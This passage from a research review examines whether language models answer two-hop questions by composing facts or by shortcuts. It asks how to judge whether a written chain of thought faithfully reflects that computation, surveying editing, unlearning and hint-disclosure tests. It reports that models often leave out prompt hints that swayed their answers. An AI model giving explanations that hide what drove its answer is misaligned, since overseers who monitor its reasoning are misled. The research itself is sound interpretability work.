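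An answer can also survive because the model has another way to recall the same fact. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) studied single facts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is German". They let only a few layers process Merkel's name and gave the other layers activity from a prompt about Bill Gates, whose mother tongue is English. If the model still answered "German", the chosen layers were enough to recall the fact. The researchers then searched for sets of layers in which every layer was necessary.

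A different set of layers also worked for 80% of the 2,000 facts tested in LLaMA 3.1 8B and 83% of the 2,000 tested in Qwen3 8B. The alternatives used more layers and finished later. In LLaMA, which has 32 layers, the original sets finished at layer 5 on average and the alternatives at layer 14. The search did not cover every combination of layers, so it may have missed some alternatives.

In the Dallas question, blocking an early look-up of Texas might therefore only move it to later layers. The model could still answer "Austin" by composing, and a researcher might mistake the surviving answer for a shortcut. Hochman and colleagues show that models can recall a fact in alternative layers, but they don't know whether models also use those layers when nobody intervenes.

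### Measuring both routes in a single answer

The Dallas graph is the most direct evidence that a single two-hop answer can draw on both routes. The answer labels used by Khandelwal and Pavlick and by Yang, Sun and colleagues suggest instead that different questions rely on different routes. Liu and colleagues' results fit either possibility, since an answer that is readable early could come from a shortcut running alone or alongside composition.

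A study of a different kind of question shows how researchers could measure the two contributions. Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026), in *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, used facts that change over time. The correct completion of "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for" is Real Madrid, but changing the year to 2020 makes it Juventus. They tested four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on questions the models answered correctly.

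The year affects the answer in two ways. The hidden state at Ronaldo's name can incorporate the year, which shifts that state toward his club at that time. The last word can also attend to the year directly, and MLPs in the upper layers then use this information to raise the right club's score.

The researchers measured these effects by controlling which positions could attend to the year. They allowed access from the name only, from the last word only, from both, or from neither. In each condition, they calculated how far the score for the correct answer exceeded the score for an answer from another year. The gain is the increase in this lead compared with having no access to the year. If the two routes simply add up, the gains should satisfy:

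G_name + G_last = G_both

The sum of the two routes' separate gains was within 5% of the combined gain in three models and 7% below it in the fourth. The gains also roughly added up for individual questions. Both routes helped on 73% to 82% of the questions where at least one did. These percentages include even very small gains, but they are based on each route's effect on the same question, not on a readout or a label.

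The balance between the routes depended on the type of fact. The route through the name supplied 64% to 75% of the combined gain for political offices, but only 20% to 46% for sports teams. The questions that relied more on a given route also tended to be the same across models. So most answers can draw on both routes, in proportions that differ from question to question.

The study covers single facts with a date, not two-hop questions, and neither route is a shortcut around a bridge entity. Its results make it more plausible that contributions add up as the invented example assumes, but they don't show that the contributions of composition and shortcuts do.

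Repeating the experiment on the Dallas question would be harder. Blocking attention can separate the effects of the year and Ronaldo's name because they occupy different positions, but blocking attention to "Dallas" would cut off both routes. Researchers would need to compare the scores for "Austin" after removing the Texas information, the direct influence of Dallas, both, or neither. Lindsey and colleagues' tests cover part of this, but they don't remove the direct influence alone.

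## Which route a stated chain should be judged against

Suppose a model answers the Dallas question with the stated chain "Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin". Both facts are true and the answer follows from them, but the model may not have reached "Austin" that way. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish how convincing an explanation is to people (plausibility) from how accurately it reflects the reasoning behind the model's prediction (faithfulness). They argue that people can't judge faithfulness by reading an explanation, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so wouldn't need the explanation.

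To check whether the chain is faithful, a researcher has to compare it with the route the model used. If both routes contributed to "Austin", the chain describes only one of them. Writing the chain can also change how the model reaches its answer, so the routes it uses when it answers without a chain may not be the right ones to compare against.

### Chains written before and after the answer

A model might answer "Austin" and explain how it knew only when the user asks. A chain written after the answer can't have influenced it and is only a report, so the natural comparison is with the latent routes that produced the answer. The model may have access to traces of that computation, because later positions can attend to the hidden states at "Dallas". But it can also write the chain without them by recalling the two facts again, as it would to justify someone else's answer.

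A chain written before the answer can help the model produce it. Once the model has written "Dallas is in Texas", it only has to recall one more fact, the capital of Texas. This avoids the timing and storage problems that can stop a model from composing the two facts latently.

The latent route may therefore be the wrong comparison for this kind of chain. Suppose a model uses only the shortcut when it must answer immediately, but when it can reason first, it recalls Texas, writes it down and then looks up the capital of Texas. A researcher who examined only the immediate answer would find no use of Texas and might call the chain unfaithful, even though it accurately describes how the model produced the answer the user received. Often there is no successful latent computation to compare the chain with, because models get many two-hop questions right only when they write out the steps.

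However, a model can reach an answer before writing the chain that leads to it. Lindsey and colleagues found something similar in poetry. Before Claude 3.5 Haiku began the line "His hunger was like a starving rabbit", features for "rabbit" were already active, and they influenced how the model wrote the line. They found planned words in about half of the poems they investigated. A model could likewise reach "Austin" by the shortcut and then write "Texas" because it leads to "Austin". The shortcut can also add to the score for "Austin" after the model has written "Texas", because the question still contains "Dallas".

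Better accuracy after written reasoning doesn't show that the model reached its answer through the written bridge either. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) identifies two other ways in which written reasoning helps models recall facts. The extra tokens allow more latent computation, and writing down related facts makes the right answer easier to recall. These two effects accounted for most of the improvement, while breaking questions into hops accounted for little of it. What the model writes still matters, because false intermediate facts made correct answers less likely.

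### Replacing the written bridge

A more direct test is to change the bridge entity in the chain and see whether the answer changes to match. The researcher lets the model write its chain, cuts the text off after "Dallas is in Texas", changes "Texas" to "California" and has the model continue. If the model answers "Sacramento", it followed the written bridge. If it answers "Austin", it either ignored the change or corrected it. Another answer, such as "Houston", would suggest that the edit confused the model.

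It matters where the text is cut. If it still includes "the capital of Texas is Austin", the model can copy "Austin" from it. If it ends with "and the capital of California is", almost any model will complete the sentence with "Sacramento", whatever the original question was.

If "Texas" is replaced with "California", a model may reject the change as a mistake because Dallas is so well known, which is different from not using the written bridge. A model would be less likely to notice the error in a question about Muleshoe, but its shortcut would probably also be weaker, so the result might not apply to Dallas. Deleting "Texas" is less informative than replacing it, because the model can recall Texas again from "Dallas".

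None of the studies covered here ran this test on two-hop questions that require the model to recall both facts from training. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) came closest in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, but they put all the facts in the prompt. They wrote 250 questions about invented entities, with two to six hops each, and had Qwen3 models write down every intermediate entity. They then changed one written entity at a time and checked whether the model gave the specific answer that the new entity led to.

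They made the change in two ways. Qwen3-4B gave the predicted answer in 88.2% of cases when they edited the text, and in 76.9% when they left the text alone but replaced the hidden states at the written entity. Replacing hidden states at random positions produced the predicted answer in only 11.3% of cases, and replacing them after the model had answered never did. The gap between the two methods was largest for two-hop questions, at 20.2 percentage points, and fell to 6.6 points for six-hop questions.

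Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text editing overstates how much models rely on what they write. But part of the gap may come from replacing the hidden states at only one layer, which left the original entity available to later positions in the layers below.

Both rates are high, but the entities in this task were made-up words, so the model could not have learned a shortcut between them or a fact that contradicted the edited step. If the edited step places Dallas in California, a learned shortcut and the fact that Dallas is in Texas could both push the model back toward "Austin". Even without such shortcuts or facts, the smaller Qwen3-1.7B followed replaced hidden states in only 68% of cases with two hops and 30% with six.

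### Studies of written reasoning on other questions

Four other studies tested written reasoning on more natural questions, but none used factual two-hop questions with a head, bridge and answer entity. The closest were the yes-or-no questions in StrategyQA, which two of the studies used. For example, answering whether Aristotle used a laptop requires knowing when he lived and when laptops appeared, but either fact can be found without the other.

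In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) used a version of the replacement test. They took chains that had led to correct answers, put a mistake into one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. Gemma-2-9B then gave a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on grade-school mathematics (GSM8K), 22.3% on academic multiple-choice questions (MMLU) and 40.9% on harder reasoning tasks (BIG-Bench Hard). In the other cases, it either carried on as if the mistake weren't there or explicitly corrected it. Two people who checked a random sample of the results found rates of 0%, 15% and 24%, so the real differences may be smaller.

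Jia and Mu conclude that a model depends more on its written steps when the task is hard for it. If so, a model might well ignore or correct a changed bridge in an easy question like the one about Dallas. But their results don't apply directly to two-hop questions, because they kept only chains with at least three steps. The rate also ranged across MMLU subjects from 7.5% for high-school psychology to 53.7% for global facts.

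They say that they tested only whether the chain affects the answer, not whether it reflects the model's internal computation. A mistake in the chain might not change the answer because the model has already worked through the correct steps internally, in which case the original chain could still describe those steps accurately.

Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *Bypassing the Rationale*, changed hidden states instead of words. They ran each model on a prompt with a chain and on one without, then copied hidden states from the second run into the chain's positions in the first. If the model relies on the chain, this should make the answer less likely. For comparison, they did the same at an equal number of positions outside the chain. Their CoT Mediation Index (CMI) compares the two effects at each layer:

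CMI = max(0, D_chain − D_control) / (D_chain + D_control)

Each D is a fall in the log-probability of the answer. If the falls are 0.5 for the chain and 0.1 for the control, the CMI is (0.5 − 0.1)/(0.5 + 0.1), or 0.67. Falls of 0.05 and 0.01 give the same result, so a CMI of 0.67 doesn't mean that two thirds of the answer came through the chain.

On StrategyQA, the average CMI across layers ranged from 0 for Qwen3-4B to 0.12 for Phi-mini-MoE. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues take low values as a sign that models can bypass their written reasoning. But they used only 20 questions, and each chain consisted of facts and sub-questions from the dataset, not the model's own text. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, nearly all the scores were zero, but the prompts contained only "Let's think step by step" and no reasoning.

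The researchers also point out that a model can read the chain in early layers and carry the information to other positions, which would make the CMI low in later layers. So the zero for Qwen3-4B doesn't necessarily conflict with the 77% that Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane found for the same model when it wrote the steps itself.

The other two studies tested whether the chain matches what the model does without writing. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, had a model write a chain and then trained it to "unlearn" one step at a time, making that step's content less likely. After each change, they asked the original question again without written reasoning. They counted the chain as faithful if unlearning any one step changed the answer. For comparison, they checked whether adding a mistake to the written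 chain changed the answer. The table shows how often each change altered the answer on StrategyQA.

| Model | Unlearning a step | Mistake in the written chain |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 31% | 32% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 71% | 48% |
| Mistral 7B | 48% | 30% |
| Phi-3 mini | 22% | 50% |

For Phi-3 mini, a mistake in its written steps changed the answer more than twice as often as unlearning a step did. For Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral 7B, unlearning had the larger effect. How much a model relies on its written steps therefore does not reliably show how much it relies on the same information when it answers without writing them.

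The Dallas chain could pass the unlearning test even if the model didn't use Texas. Unlearning "the capital of Texas is Austin" might make the model less likely to say "Austin" by any route, including the shortcut, and one changed answer is enough to pass. Unlearning only "Dallas is in Texas" would be a better test.

If the answer doesn't change after unlearning, Tutek and colleagues don't conclude that the chain is unfaithful. The unlearning may have failed, or the model may have used several valid reasoning paths, so losing one made little difference. They therefore treat their results as a lower bound on how often chains are faithful. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) adds a graded version of the test that measures the share of steps whose removal changes the answer, so a two-step chain could score 0,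 0.5 or 1.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, compared a model's internal features when it answered directly and when it answered after a chain. They recorded the features active at the answer position in each run, then removed the shared ones from the direct run:

Δp = P(answer) − P(answer after removing the shared features)

The larger the fall, the more faithful they consider the chain. Removing the same number of other active features had almost no effect. But overlap between the two runs only weakly predicted Δp. When both measures were split at the median, high overlap raised the chance of a high Δp only from 50% to 54%.

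The tests covered mathematics, logic and science. On the Dallas question, the shared features might include one for naming a capital, which could matter on either route. A high Δp would therefore not show that the model had used Texas. To test that, the researchers would need to remove the shared Texas features separately.

Both teams studied only questions that the model answered the same way with and without a chain. That leaves out questions the model can answer only by writing the steps. Matching answers also don't show that the model reached them in the same way. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that many tests of faithfulness assume two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. Jacovi and Goldberg don't endorse that assumption.

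### Five standards for a stated chain

There are at least five ways to decide whether the Dallas chain is faithful. The table applies each to a model that, if it answered without writing out a chain, would use only composition, only the shortcut, or both.

| The chain is faithful if... | Composition only | Shortcut only | Both routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas had some effect on the answer | Yes | No | Yes |
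| Composition contributed most | Yes | No | Only if composition was stronger |
| Changing Texas internally would change the answer | Yes | No | Depends on both strengths and the replacement |
| It also discloses any shortcut | Yes | No | No |
| The answer depends on the written "Texas" | Could be either | Could be either | Could be either |

The first four standards agree when only one route runs and can disagree when both do. Suppose composition adds 1 point to the score for "Austin" and the shortcut adds 4. A chain that states Texas as the intermediate step meets the standard that the step had some effect, but not the standard that composition contributed most. If composition added 4 points and the shortcut added 1, the chain would meet both standards but still fail to disclose the shortcut.

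The route that contributed most to an answer doesn't determine whether replacing Texas would change that answer. Suppose composition adds 3 points to the score for "Austin" and the shortcut adds 2. If a researcher replaces Texas with a state that the model links only weakly to its capital, composition might add only 1 point to the new capital. The model would still answer "Austin", by 2 points to 1, although composition contributed most to the original answer. Conversely, if the model links the replacement state to its capital especially strongly, the answer could change even though the shortcut contributed most.

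The standard based on the written "Texas" can give a different result from the others even when only one route runs. A model that takes the shortcut when it answers immediately might use the written "Texas" when it reasons first. A model that composes internally might reach "Austin" before it writes the chain and then not use what it wrote. A chain written after the answer always fails this standard, because the answer can't depend on words the model hasn't written yet.

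### Arguments for and against each standard

The case for requiring only some effect is that a chain naming Texas doesn't rule out other influences. If Texas helped to produce "Austin", the chain is true, even if incomplete. Tutek and colleagues come close to this view when they distinguish using several reasoning paths from being unfaithful. But under this standard, a tiny effect would be enough. If composition supplied 0.1 of the 5 points for "Austin", the chain would badly mislead a reader about how the model reached its answer.

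Requiring composition to contribute most of the score would solve that problem, and people usually want a short explanation to give the main reason for an answer. But under this standard a stated chain would pass if composition supplied 51% of the score and fail if it supplied 49%, although the two computations are almost the same. The standard also requires separate measurements of both routes, which nobody has yet made for a recalled two-hop answer. No paper discussed here proposes it.

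A reader might instead want to know what the model would say if the facts were different. In that case, the better question is whether the answer would change if Texas changed. This is also easier to test, because a researcher can replace Texas without measuring the shortcut. The replacement has to happen inside the model, because changing "Dallas" to "Oakland" in the question changes the input to both routes, and either could then produce "Sacramento". When Shi changed questions in this way, the model kept its original answer on 7.9% of them. This method identifies answers that don't depend on the head entity, but it can't distinguish composition from a shortcut that starts there.

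Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, explains why asking whether a result would change without something can miss real causes. Suppose Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock is enough to break it. The bottle would have broken without Suzy's rock, and it would have broken without Billy's, but it would be strange to conclude that neither rock broke it. Similarly, a model could use Texas to reach "Austin" and still say "Austin" if Texas were removed.

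Mueller adds that causes in neural networks are often additive, so each one has a measurable effect even when the final answer stays the same. Mueller recommends activating a component where it is normally inactive, as well as removing it where it is active.

The strongest reason to require disclosure is that readers will otherwise trust the chain too much. They would expect the answer to change if the stated facts changed, but a strong shortcut could lead the model to keep answering "Austin" even after Texas had moved its capital.

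Researchers have applied a similar requirement to hints in prompts. For example, they might add a line saying that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. If the model switches to A and its chain doesn't mention the professor, they count the chain as unfaithful. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, attribute this test to papers by Turpin and colleagues, Chen and colleagues, and Chua and Evans. Zaman and Srivastava repeated the test with three small models, and in every setting at least 80% of the chains failed.

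Zaman and Srivastava argue that a chain that leaves out an influence is incomplete but not necessarily unfaithful. A model's computation involves many parts working at once, so any short account has to omit something. Other tests classified many of the same chains as faithful. When they made Llama 3.2 3B unlearn a step, its answer changed for at least half of the chains they could test this way.

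They also found that a model often mentions the hint if it gets more attempts. With the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 chains from Gemma 3 4B mentioned it was close to 90%. The chance would be about this high even if each chain had only a 13% chance of mentioning the hint (1 − 0.87¹⁶ = 89%), and a reader who saw only one chain would then usually not learn about it. More attempts made little difference when the hint was in the prompt's metadata or marked by black squares.

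A shortcut is also harder to disclose than a hint. The model can quote the professor's opinion because it is in the prompt, but the link from Dallas to Austin comes from training, and the model may be unable to detect that the link contributed to its answer. Nobody seems to have argued for or against requiring models to disclose shortcuts in two-hop answers.

When a model writes a chain before its answer, there is a good case for testing whether the answer depends on the written "Texas". People who monitor a model's reasoning want to know whether the steps they read control what it does next. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane use their version of this test to measure faithfulness. Jia and Mu distinguish this dependence from faithfulness, because a chain can control the answer without reflecting the model's internal computation.

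This standard can penalize a model for being right. If the chain says that Dallas is in California, a model should correct the error and answer "Austin", but it would then fail a test that a model answering "Sacramento" would pass. A better test would count explicit corrections separately from cases where the model ignores the change without comment.

### Faithfulness as a matter of degree

Jacovi and Goldberg argue against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation approximates what the model did, so it always loses information, and researchers who look for a case where it fails will eventually find one. Jacovi and Goldberg call for graded measures that show when an explanation is faithful enough to be useful. The grades could apply to a model and task, to a group of similar inputs or even to a single input.

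A graded measure suits answers that draw on both routes. If composition supplied 3 of the 5 points for "Austin", a researcher could report that the chain describes 60% of the support for the answer. If it supplied 2 points, the figure would be 40%, whereas a measure with a cutoff at half would change from faithful to unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg don't discuss answers that several routes produce together, so this is a new application of their idea.

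A grader still has to choose which quantity to measure, and the choice depends on whether the model wrote the chain before or after its answer. A model might get only 40% of its latent support for "Austin" from composition, but follow the written bridge 90% of the time when it reasons first. The 40% is the relevant figure for a chain written after the answer and the 90% for one written before it, so an average of the two wouldn't describe either case.

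Users still need to decide how faithful an explanation must be. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation. A convincing but unfaithful explanation could be the worst outcome, so the judge would need a high standard. Someone checking a trivia answer could accept a lower one. For recalled two-hop questions, none of these papers argues for a particular threshold or specifies which of the five standards should apply when both routes contribute.
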